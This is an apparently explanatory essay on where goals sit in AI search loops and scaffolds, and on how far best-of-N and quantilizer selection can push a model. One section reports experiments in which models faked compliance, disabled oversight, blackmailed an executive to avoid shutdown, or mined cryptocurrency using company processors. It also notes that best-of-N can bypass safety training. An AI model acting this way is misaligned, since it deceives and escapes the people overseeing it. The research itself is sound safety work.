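A 2023 proposal deliberately puts nearly all the agency in the scaffold. It starts from a raw language model, trained only to predict text. The scaffold runs Monte Carlo tree search over whole conversations, using the model to predict what the human will say next and what score the human will give the conversation at the end.

The scaffold compresses each message with a code based on the model's own probabilities. A random string in this code decompresses into a typical message, so the scaffold can search over code symbols and stay close to sensible text. The result roughly approximates AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises its expected reward using an ideal predictor. The language model replaces the ideal predictor, and tree search replaces exact maximisation.

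The appeal is that anyone can see what the system is maximising, which here is the final score. The proposal to surround a disinterested predictor with readable code has the same appeal.

A related argument is that whether a system seems to have goals depends on where we draw its boundary. A text predictor's inputs and outputs may show no wants worth worrying about. But if we include a scaffold that repeatedly prompts the predictor for ways to advance a project, the combined system's behaviour may be well described as wanting the project to succeed. Developers have a reason to make this larger system better at getting past obstacles, since that makes it more useful. They could therefore end up with a powerful optimiser without training a network that had goals of its own.

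The tree-search proposal does less well on the swap test. The scaffold's rule is to maximise the predicted score, but the model largely determines what earns a high score. If a new model predicts that readers will reward flattery, the same search will look for flattery. The proposal itself notes that goal-seeking characters in the model's text could complicate its account. The argument about boxes has a similar limit, because the goal appears when the box contains both the model and the scaffold, and a scaffold without a model can't advance a project either.

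Both arguments also assume that the core is a plain predictor, but most current loops use models that have been trained further, often by reinforcement learning on tasks with a definite measure of success.

### The case for the model

That further training is one of the main concerns of *Goals Without Authors*, from the non-profit AI safety organisation LawZero. It distinguishes explicit from implicit agency. Explicit agency comes from a visible loop, in which a controller keeps prompting the model to act until the task is done. Implicit agency is goal-directed behaviour that training produces without the designers specifying it. A model first learns to imitate human writing, much of it by people pursuing goals. Reinforcement learning then pushes it towards behaving as one coherent agent that plans to succeed.

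*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) made an earlier version of the first half of this argument. It argued that a language model as a whole is not an agent, but can represent the beliefs and goals of whoever seems to have written its prompt. To illustrate this, Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 short documents from an imaginary encyclopedia with three types of author. One type believed a set of claims A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. The documents did not state their author's type.

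About a third of the documents the network generated fitted an A-type author, a third fitted a B-type author, and the rest fitted only the third type, so the network did not express any single set of beliefs. But a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the average for A-type documents, 89% of the resulting samples were A-type. On this view, a raw model contains many possible agents and the context selects one, so a scaffold's prompt can give the model a goal without adding any search.

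LawZero makes the stronger claim that some drives persist regardless of the prompt. Its most striking evidence is a report by Alibaba researchers that one of the company's AI agents had connected to an outside address and used company processors to mine cryptocurrency. LawZero also cites an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus complied with harmful requests, and its written reasoning showed that it did so to avoid a threatened consequence. In other experiments, models disabled oversight mechanisms, or blackmailed an executive over an affair when threatened with shutdown.

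LawZero acknowledges that parts of these experiments were contrived. The models that disabled oversight were told to achieve their goal "at all costs", so the prompt may explain much of what they did. Claude stopped blackmailing when the researchers told it to put ethical principles first. These models also acted inside scaffolds that gave them tools and opportunities. The Claude 3 Opus result is better evidence for drives in the model, because the behaviour came from a conflict with preferences from earlier training, and no search loop was selecting for it. LawZero uses this evidence to argue for its own alternative, a system that estimates whether statements are true, but the distinction between explicit and implicit agency doesn't depend on whether that design succeeds.

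### Goal-directedness without an outer search

Several teams have tested how far models pursue a goal when no scaffold is selecting among their answers. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate a model's willingness to pursue a goal from its ability to reach it. They compared what a model achieved with what it could have achieved by using all its relevant abilities:

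$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result at full ability} - \text{random result}}$$

If random choices produce a 15 cm tower on average and full use of the model's abilities would produce a 17 cm tower, a model that builds a 16.5 cm tower scores 0.75. A weak model can still score 1 if it makes full use of its abilities.

The tasks involved stacking three to five virtual blocks. In one, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. Each block was 5 to 10 cm high, and the model could measure any block as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10%. The team first asked the model only to estimate a block's height, then used its errors to simulate how well it could do on the full task.

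Measuring each block 16 times instead of once reduces the chance that a model will rank an 8 cm block above an 8.5 cm block from about a third to about 4%.

All eight models took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure the blocks again, but it measured each only once and built a poor tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, with very high but imperfect scores on a task that combined planning with building. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but did not make it fully goal-directed.

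These models are well over a year old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. Everitt and colleagues also tried models that reason at length, but couldn't test them systematically because the models often made up the environment's replies. The scores cover only the goal in the prompt, but a model that stops measuring early may be following a preference for short answers learned in training, which would itself be a sort of goal.

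The experiment still shows that a model can pursue a goal, to varying degrees, without a search loop around it. Models usually fell short because they put too little effort into gathering information, which a scaffold can easily correct by requiring 16 measurements of every block. Adding a loop can therefore make a system more goal-directed even if the loop adds no new goal.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked inside a model as it worked. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, try to reach a goal square on walled grids ranging from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time, with no outer search. It became less accurate as the grids got larger or had more walls, but its accuracy did not change significantly when the team rotated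 the grid, reflected it, or swapped the start and the goal. When the goal moved, the model's moves followed it, much as the mouse in Kenton's example follows the cheese.

In one version, the model had to collect a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. The team then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The team suspects that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, this is a small, harmless example of a tendency learned in training that competes with the goal in the prompt.

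The team also trained small networks, called probes, to read the model's activations. One probe reconstructed a rough map of the grid, with about 70% of the squares correct. Even on the largest grids, its estimates of the agent's and goal's positions were off by less than two squares on average. More than half of the model's mistaken moves would have been correct on the decoded map. This suggests that the model often had the right goal but an inaccurate map of the grid.

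Another probe had to predict the next ten moves at once. In the table, "before" means the probe read the activations before the model had written any reasoning.

| Moves predicted correctly in a row | Probe, before reasoning | Probe, after reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| First five moves | 7.3% | Lower than before reasoning | 0.1% |
| First seven moves | 3.8% | Lower than before reasoning | 0.006% |

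The model therefore carried some information about later steps before it wrote any reasoning. After it reasoned, a probe could decode the next move more easily, but the longer plan became harder to decode. Random guessing is a weak comparison, however, because real routes often repeat the same move several times, and a probe could learn that pattern without finding a plan. Arghal and colleagues also could not establish that the model used the information. In preliminary tests, changing the model's activations altered its moves only when they edited every layer at once.

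These results count against treating the heuristic core as a passive source of proposals. They show that a model can represent roughly where a goal is and act on that over many steps, with nothing outside the model comparing alternatives. They are weaker evidence for LawZero's view, because the prompt supplied the goal in both experiments and the only sign of a different goal was the attraction to a useless key.

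### Goals that borrow their machinery

The word "scaffold" suggests that the code supports the model. *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* (Bagiński, 2026) offers a way to see the model as supporting the code. It draws on the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who distinguishes things that reproduce by themselves from scaffolded reproducers, which rely on machinery that is not their own. A virus, the standard example, carries the information for making more viruses but needs a cell to make them.

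By analogy, a scaffolded agent would be something that specifies a goal and relies on outside machinery to pursue it. A test suite fits this well. It does nothing while stored on a disk, but once a programmer puts it in a loop with a model, the whole system works to pass the tests. Bagiński also describes the counterpart, an agent with a goal-shaped hole, which can pursue many goals but needs someone to supply one. A general-purpose assistant fits that description reasonably well before it receives a prompt.

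People disagree about where the goal is in a search loop because the specification and the ability to act on it are in different places, and neither would count as a complete agent by itself. This separation also explains why a small file of tests can redirect a very capable system.

The category is hard to limit, though. A person who uses a hammer or a car also relies on outside machinery, and Bagiński is unsure whether that person counts as a scaffolded agent. The suggested difference is that people have hands and brains that can use almost any tool, while a virus needs a particular kind of cell. By that standard, a test suite is like a virus, and a coding agent that can find and install its own tools is much less like one. Comparing the model to a cell may also make the model look better than it is, because the comparison assumes the model has no aims that could compete with the goal it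 receives.

### Is the goal only in the description?

The goal may have no definite location. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system is an agent depends on a set of prior choices, which it calls a reference frame. One choice is where the system ends and its environment begins, and nearly every agent allows several plausible boundaries. For a coding agent, the boundary could enclose only the model, the model and its scaffold, or both of these and the developer who writes the tests.

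Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In their view, a measure like MacDermott's shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They ask how anyone could tell a player who wants to win a tennis match from one who wants to win it by a certain margin. The median-function loop has the same problem when its tests also accept a plain average, because its behaviour doesn't show whether its goal is to compute medians, compute averages or just pass the tests.

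Rajcic and Søgaard raise two further problems. If a second mouse competes for the cheese, each animal's best move depends on the other's, and the calculations soon become unmanageable, which is a problem for measuring teams of agents. Looking inside the system may not help either, because different networks can implement the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned, but the classifier did no better than chance.

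That experiment is a harsh test of inspecting a model's internals, since raw weights are much harder to interpret than activations recorded while a network is working on a problem. Arghal's team did recover useful information from activations, namely the location of the goal square. But a model trying to avoid that square would have to represent its location too, so showing that the model was trying to get there also requires evidence from its behaviour.

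*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. It recommends studying how each component works and how the components interact. It also holds that genuine agency requires the highest of three classes of information processing, so some systems would not qualify however an observer described them.

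Kenton's team accepts part of the sceptical view. Their method classifies something as a decision or a goal only relative to the variables in the model, and a coarser choice of variables can make two agents count as one. But once those variables are fixed, the experiments have definite results. For example, editing a test suite changes which programs a loop returns, whatever anyone calls the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in appropriate settings, provided people state the assumptions behind them.

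Where a developer should draw the boundary depends on what they want to predict. If they want to know which answers a loop will select, they need to include the evaluator and the controller. Predicting what the model will do under a different scaffold calls for studying the model alone, with tests for drives that persist across prompts. If an unwanted behaviour remains after the scaffold changes, the model is the first place to look for the cause. If changing the evaluator's tests removes the behaviour, the evaluator was probably the source.

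## How far can selection move a model from its usual outputs?

A loop that draws several answers and returns one can only return something the model wrote, whatever the evaluator rewards. If the model almost never writes harmful answers, the loop will seldom have one to choose. This is the main reason to think that a heuristic core limits the risks of a search loop. A short calculation shows how strong the limit is for best-of-N.

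### The N-fold cap

Suppose a model gives some output $y$ with probability $p$ on a single draw. Best-of-N can return $y$ only if it appears among the N samples, and the coverage formula gives the chance of that:

$$P_{\text{best-of-}N}(y) \le 1-(1-p)^N \le Np$$

Best-of-N selection can make an output at most N times as likely, however bad the evaluator is. The same limit applies to whole categories of output. If $p$ is the total probability of all harmful answers, in any wording, best-of-N returns one with probability at most $Np$.

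In the worst case, the evaluator ranks the harmful answer first, so the loop returns it whenever the model produces it. The table shows what happens if the model produces that answer once in 100,000 draws.

| Samples | Chance that the loop returns the harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% |
| 64 | 0.064% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |

The risk stays small with 64 samples. With 10,000, the largest number that Brown's team drew per problem, it is almost one in ten.

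Few outputs come close to the cap of an N-fold increase in probability. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) derives each output's exact probability from its place in the evaluator's ranking. If a rare output outscores a share $v$ of single samples, best-of-N multiplies its probability by about $Nv^{N-1}$. With 64 samples, only outputs in roughly the top 6% become more likely, and an output that outscores 90% of samples becomes about 12 times less likely. A loop whose evaluator gives harmful answers low scores is therefore safer than the model alone.

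The cap also limits good outputs. If a model finds a certain proof once in a million tries, 64 samples will find it at most 0.0064% of the time. A developer who raises N to reach rarer proofs also loosens the cap on rare harms. Beirami and colleagues point out that people can also deliberately use best-of-N to get around a model's safety training by scoring answers for harmfulness.

### The average shift

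Researchers usually measure the distance between a loop and its model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Imagine reading one answer and guessing whether it came from the loop or from the model alone. If the answer is ten times as likely under the loop, it is ten-to-one evidence for the loop. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the loop's answers:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{loop}}\left[\log \frac{P_{\text{loop}}(y)}{P_{\text{model}}(y)}\right]$$

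With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A divergence of zero means that the loop and the model have identical distributions.

For best-of-N, many papers had used the formula

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

If we average the logarithm of the multiplier $Nv^{N-1}$ over the ranks that best-of-N selects, we get 4.16 − 0.98, or 3.17 nats, for N = 64. This corresponds to typical evidence of about 24 to 1. For N = 10,000, the average is 8.21 nats.

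Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula gives only an upper bound on the divergence. Their simplest example is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, with an evaluator that prefers 1. As N grows, the loop almost always returns 1, but this only doubles the probability of that output. The true divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when every output is so rare that the samples are unlikely to include duplicates. This is often true of long answers, but not of answers to questions such as "What is the capital of France?"

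A small KL divergence is a much weaker guarantee than the N-fold cap, because it limits only an average. If the model gives the harmful answer with probability 1 in 100,000, another system could return it about a third of the time and still be only 3.17 nats from the model, provided it otherwise behaved normally. Best-of-64 has the same KL bound but returns the answer at most 0.064% of the time. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh and Nitsure, 2024) connects the two guarantees by bounding a family of divergences that starts from KL and puts more and more weight on the outputs whose probability rose most. At the far end of the family, the bound tends to log N, which is the N-fold cap in logarithmic form.

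### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a similar limit in a 2016 workshop paper. Her design, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution over actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%.

No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution, a property that Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states as a formal lemma. Taylor's cost guarantee follows directly. Let $c(a)$ be the hidden cost of action $a$, which is never negative and which the designers may know nothing about. If $D$ is the base distribution and $Q$ the quantilizer's, then

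$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

If ordinary human actions cause an average of $100 in unforeseen damage, a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most $1,000 on average, whatever form the damage takes. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that no other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. The guarantee allows a method to make any action up to $1/q$ times as likely as it ordinarily is, and expected utility is highest when the highest-ranked actions get the full increase, as they do in a quantilizer.

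Best-of-N has the same cap when $N = 1/q$, so the cost guarantee applies to it too. They differ in how they treat outputs below the very top:

| Place in the evaluator's ranking | Multiplier, quantilizer with $q = 1/64$ | Multiplier, best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|
| Very top | 64 | 64 |
| 1% from the top | 64 | 34 |
| 5% from the top | 0 | 2.5 |
| 10% from the top | 0 | 0.08 |

A loop that keeps sampling until an answer reaches a set score is an exact quantilizer, with $q$ equal to the share of answers that reach that score. This can be dangerous if nobody knows the share. If only one answer in a million reaches the score, the loop may make a harmful answer a million times as likely. Limiting the number of attempts caps this increase, so the median-function loop described at the start, which stops after 20 tries, can't raise any output's probability more than 20-fold.

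The cost guarantee is incomplete when an evaluator can badly underrate actions as well as overrate them. If ordinary actions often have large hidden costs offset by equally large hidden benefits, selection may multiply the costs and lose the benefits. Carey proves that quantilizers offer the best guarantee when there is a limit to how far the evaluator can underrate an action. Without such a limit, only plain imitation of the demonstrators has any guarantee.

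Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but its reward measured how far it leaned. A system trained to maximise the reward leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers built from human play did better than the maximisers on all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two.

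### Choosing at every step

Tree search weakens the cap because it selects many times within one answer. If a loop writes a solution in ten steps, sampling four options for each step and keeping the best, each choice can make a step up to four times as likely. The whole solution can then become up to $4^{10}$ (about a million) times as likely.

The actual increase depends on how likely each step was before selection. If every step on a harmful path has probability 0.1, at least one of four samples contains it with probability $1-0.9^4$, or about 0.34. An evaluator that always prefers these steps makes each one 3.4 times as likely. Over ten steps, the path's probability rises about 230,000-fold, from one in 10 billion to about one in 43,000.

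The loop needs only 40 short samples to do this, about as much text as four complete answers. Choosing the best of four complete answers would have raised the path's probability at most fourfold. The number of model calls and the amount of computation are therefore poor guides to how far a loop can move from its model's usual outputs.

KL divergence also accumulates, and Beirami and colleagues prove that its upper bound grows in proportion to the number of selections. Choosing the best of four candidates at each step gives a bound of 0.64 nats per step, or 6.4 nats over ten steps. A loop that chose once among complete answers would need about 1,600 of them to reach the same bound.

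A controller can restore a cap on the whole answer by keeping a running total across steps. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which aims to reduce copyright risk, adds up the largest possible increase in log-probability at each token relative to a safe model, and restricts later tokens to keep the total within a fixed limit. A search loop could do the same. With an overall cap of 64, it could make three best-of-4 choices, since $4^3 = 64$, but would then have to accept the model's first suggestion at every remaining step, which would remove most of the benefit of a long search.

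### Is the base distribution benign?

A 64-fold cap is reassuring only if harmful outputs are rare enough to begin with. Training a model to predict what decent people write may not make them so. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a model can be close to a predictor of trusted people without being close to the people themselves.

Selection can cause problems because even a good predictor is uncertain. Suppose that the people in the training data would never take some action, but the predictor has too little evidence to rule it out and gives it a probability of 0.001. Best-of-64 sampling from the predictor's distribution could then produce the action about 6% of the time, although the same sampling from the people's real behaviour would never produce it.

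Unfamiliar situations make this worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that when something unprecedented happens, an ideal predictor must assign some probability to people starting to behave in a simple new way. An optimiser can exploit that probability to switch to a policy that gets nearly the maximum reward. The KL divergence added by switching depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that describes the event and the reward. More human data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, which happens extremely slowly.

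The researchers tested whether something similar happens in practice by using reinforcement learning to train an agent on top of Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and its reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. Each agent had a KL budget for the whole conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward per reply. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself predicted more of them. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only part of the time. Ten nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and the team doubted that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who kept answering with silence.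 When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the untrained teacher above the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

These agents had learned a new policy, so the experiment does not measure selection directly. The proof also concerns an idealised predictor that nobody could build. But the budgets allow a rough comparison. By the formula above, best-of-N would need about 60,000 complete answers to reach 10 nats, while the bound for best-of-4 at every step passes 10 nats after 16 steps. The failures to expect are simple and repetitive, because a model readily continues a pattern once a few selected steps have started it.

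Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model of the demonstrators that is still plausible. If one of those models gives an action probability zero, the base does too, and selection can't raise it. The system uses the leftover probability to ask a person for help. In theory, a cap on divergence from this base also caps divergence from the real people, provided the true model is among the plausible ones. Nobody yet knows how to compute this base efficiently.

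### Harms that build up across calls

The cap applies to one call to the loop, but a deployed loop may answer millions of questions. If the model alone gives a harmful answer with probability 1 in 100,000, it has a 1% chance of giving at least one over 1,000 questions. Best-of-64 can raise that chance to 47%.

This multiplication is predictable if each harm stands alone, but harms that depend on a combination of actions are harder to bound. If a system quantilizes two decisions separately, each with $q = 1/8$, a particular pair can become up to 64 times as likely. If it ranks complete pairs instead, with the same $q$, a pair can become at most eight times as likely. MIRI lists repeated decisions among the situations where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

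A limit on each action doesn't limit what the actions do together, as an early thought experiment about quantilizers shows. A trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and its base distribution is a coin toss. Selection can at most double the probability of each trade, so no single trade looks unusual. But a million trades could encode a dangerous program, which another computer then runs. Doubling the probability of every trade could make that sequence up to $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ times as likely as it would be with coin tosses. Ordinary selection is very unlikely to find the sequence, since nothing rewards it.

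Loops that feed their results back into the prompt, as AlphaEvolve does, have a similar problem because earlier selection helps shape each round's base distribution. After ten rounds of best-of-4, the limit relative to the original prompt is again about a millionfold, even though the limit for each round is only fourfold.

### Is a core close to pure prediction safe?

The cap also provides little assurance if the core pursues goals of its own. Such a core may behave well on nearly every test and badly in the few situations where bad behaviour would serve its aims. In those situations $p$ is already high, so the core is likely to produce the harmful output even without selection.

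A common argument against this worry is that a language model trained on text simulates authors and has no aims of its own, much as Andreas argued, and that reinforcement learning is what creates a dangerous agent. On this view, a small amount of reinforcement learning won't move the model far from being a simulator, so developers can build very capable assistants that remain safe.

One alignment researcher who had publicly taught this view later retracted it. The researcher still accepts the argument for useful models that are not very capable planners, but not for systems that can do research beyond human ability. The researcher argues that such systems must handle obstacles nobody foresaw, which they can do only by choosing actions for their consequences. They must therefore have some goal-directedness, whether they were trained with a lot of reinforcement learning or a little. On this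 view, the amount of fine-tuning and the KL distance from a base model are both the wrong things to measure.

The retraction also questions whether language models simulate a writer's thinking. A faithful simulation of a kind person's thinking would share that person's goals, but developers train models to predict text, and that training doesn't ensure that the models reproduce how the writer thought.

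One reply from defenders is that being able to pursue goals is different from having a fixed goal. A capable model might pursue whatever goal is in its prompt and have no goal the rest of the time. Their opponents answer that this state is unstable, because inconsistent goals get in the way of long projects. For example, a person who ignored free money every Tuesday would regret it on Wednesday and try to change. This is a reason to expect some pressure towards consistency, but it doesn't show how strong the pressure is, or that it would act on a model whose calls are short and leave no memory.

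Another reply is that superhuman research from a single model is unnecessary, because many copies of a human-level model, inside a scaffold that checks their work, might do enough safety research to make better systems possible. Sceptics respond that human-level research already requires goals, and that "solve alignment properly" is too vague to check. The argument for using many copies is stronger for work that can be checked exactly, such as formal proofs.

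A third reply is to change how the core is trained. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* agrees that imitating human text plausibly teaches a model human drives, so it doesn't treat an ordinary language model as a safe core. It proposes training data that would record most texts as claims that someone made. A sentence expressing a wish for power would then be evidence about its author rather than an example for the model to continue. Training would also never reward a prediction for its effects on the world.

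The paper bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by a product $C \times R$. $R$ is the largest share that dangerous predictors make up at any level of training error, before training favours some predictors over others, and $C$ is the most that training can multiply that share. This bound has the same form as the N-fold cap. With invented numbers, if $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that $C$ and $R$ are both small but measures neither. Its guarantee does not cover the safety of agentic scaffolds built around the predictor.

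Search loops suggest a further reply to the retraction. Its argument shows that a very capable system must choose actions for their consequences, but not that the language model must make those choices. A scaffold could do the planning while the model only predicts. The original hope therefore remains plausible for designs such as AlphaEvolve, but less so for the 1,000-agent proof team, whose model did most of its own planning.

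## What goes wrong when the evaluator is imperfect?

A search loop returns the answer that scores highest, even if the evaluator overrated it. Over-optimisation means selecting so hard on an imperfect score that true quality stops improving or gets worse. It can happen even if the evaluator is right about nearly every answer.

### The winner's curse

When several bidders estimate the value of the same item, the highest bid usually comes from someone who has overestimated it, so the winner tends to overpay. Economists call this the winner's curse. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that best-of-N has the same problem. Each score reflects both the answer's quality and the evaluator's error, so the top-scoring answer is likely to be both unusually good and unusually overrated.

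Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus an error, and that the two are independent and each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring of 100 answers will then score about 3.5 on average, but only half of that is quality, even though the score of a random answer is right on average.

This alone doesn't make more sampling harmful. With 1,000 answers, the winner's average quality rises from 1.8 to 2.3. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that with errors of this kind, true quality always rises along with the score. Quality falls only if the overestimates are worst among the highest-scoring answers.

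### An evaluator that is right 99% of the time

Imagine a model that gives three kinds of answer to a question, with scores and true quality out of ten:

| Kind of answer | Share of samples | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89% | 5 | 5 |
| Good | 10% | 9 | 9 |
| Impressive but wrong | 1% | 10 | 1 |

Best-of-N returns an impressive but wrong answer whenever it draws one, which happens with probability $1-0.99^N$. It returns an ordinary answer only if all N are ordinary, with probability $0.89^N$. Otherwise it returns a good one. The average true quality is therefore $1 + 8(0.99^N) - 4(0.89^N)$.

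| Samples | Average score | Average true quality | Chance of returning the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.45 | 5.36 | 1% |
| 4 | 6.53 | 6.18 | 4% |
| 16 | 8.53 | 7.19 | 15% |
| 64 | 9.47 | 5.20 | 47% |
| 256 | 9.92 | 1.61 | 92% |

Quality peaks at 16 or 17 samples. Up to that point, extra samples mostly add good answers, which are ten times as common as wrong ones. Once the loop nearly always has a good answer to choose from, further samples mainly increase the chance of drawing a wrong one. With 64 samples, the result is worse on average than a single answer, even though the average score is still rising. A developer who tracked only the scores would see steady improvement, and one who checked the evaluator on random answers would find it exactly right 99% of the time.

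### Early measurements

Gao and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, measured this rise and fall in 2022. Human ratings for so many answers would have cost too much, so they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences, then used those to select among answers. For best-of-N, the average true score followed a simple curve:

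$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the divergence between the loop's output distribution and the model's, $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly errors reduce it. The team chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000.

The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. Since the divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of N, the decline can be very gradual. If quality peaked at 32 samples, it would return to the level of a single answer only at about 60,000 samples under this formula.

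Larger reward models and more training data reduced the damage. The team found no equally clean relationship for the amount of data, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that they gave no explicit law for it. A larger generator gained less from selection but over-optimised by about the same amount.

The team expected that most of the decline came from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, however long they get. Selection then favours very long answers, where the pattern no longer holds.

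### When the fall must come

Khalaf and colleagues derive the conditions under which average quality rises and then falls as N grows. They replace each score with its percentile $u$, the share of the model's ordinary answers that it beats. The percentile of the best of N answers has density $N u^{N-1}$ and an average of $N/(N+1)$, so it moves towards the top as N grows. Suppose quality rises with the score up to some percentile and falls beyond it. A large enough N will then always push the loop into the range where quality falls, and average quality has at most one peak as N increases. If quality starts to fall at a low enough percentile, the peak is at N = 1 and any selection lowers average quality.

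For instance, let the quality of an answer at percentile $u$ be $u - u^{100}$. This is almost the same as the percentile for most answers, but it turns down at about the 95th percentile and reaches zero at the top. Averaging over the density gives

$$\frac{N}{N+1} - \frac{N}{N+100}$$

which is highest at N = 10, where it is 0.82. Best-of-100 scores 0.49, exactly the same as a single answer.

The HedgeTune method finds this peak from data. A developer collects answers with both evaluator scores and trusted ratings, then converts the scores to percentiles. The program weights the ratings by the density for different values of N and looks for the N at which the average stops rising, without running the loop at each N. The method needs trusted ratings, which is reasonable if a better judge exists but is too slow or expensive to use on every answer. The chosen N may be wrong if users start asking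 different kinds of questions.

Another option is to keep N fixed and select less greedily. Soft best-of-N picks each answer with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s}$, where $s$ is its score. A very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-N, and $\lambda = 0$ ignores the scores. In one experiment, the team took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and reversed the relationship between score and quality among the top 5%. With a well-chosen $\lambda$, the soft version had about 10% higher true quality than best-of-N from around 50 samples. With some trained reward models that were wrong throughout, it was best to ignore the scores. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, also find that softer selection helps most when the reward model is poor.

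### Why even the best N can fall short

Best-of-N isn't always a good method, even when N is chosen well. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the best that any method could guarantee with a flawed evaluator.

Their result depends on two quantities. The first, $\varepsilon$, is the evaluator's typical error (the root mean square) over the model's ordinary answers, with quality measured from 0 to 1. The second, $C$, measures how far the model would have to shift to answer ideally. It is the average, over the answers an ideal system gives, of how many times likelier each answer is under that system than under the model. If the ideal system draws only from the best 5% of the model's answers, $C$ is 20. They call $C$ coverage, though it isn't the chance that at least one sample is correct.

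Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of the ideal by at most

$$\frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

The first term is the risk of drawing too few samples to find a good answer. The second follows from the N-fold cap. Selection can multiply the mean squared error by at most N, so it can multiply the typical error by at most $\sqrt{N}$. For example, an evaluator that is completely wrong about one answer in 10,000 and exactly right about the rest has $\varepsilon = 0.01$. With 100 samples the second term is 0.1, but with 10,000 it is 1, which is the whole quality scale, so the bound guarantees nothing.

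In best-of-N, the choice of N determines both how well the search finds good answers and how exposed it is to the evaluator's errors. In the worst case, even the best choice of N leaves a shortfall proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the best possible method's shortfall is proportional to $\varepsilon$. If the evaluator became 1,000 times more accurate, the best method's shortfall would shrink 1,000-fold and best-of-N's only 100-fold. But best-of-N does nearly as well as any method if the ideal system makes no single answer much more than $C$ times as likely, as in the example of the best 5%.

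Huang and colleagues propose a method that separates the two jobs. It draws N answers and uses their scores to set a threshold. It then draws more answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. A second setting, $\beta$, limits how much more likely selection can make any answer. With scores between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is about ten times as likely, however large N is. The method resembles a quantilizer, except that it gives more weight to higher scores. On GSM8K, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the new method's didn't decline. However, choosing the best $\beta$ requires some idea of how inaccurate the evaluator is.

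### Lowering the scores of unusual answers

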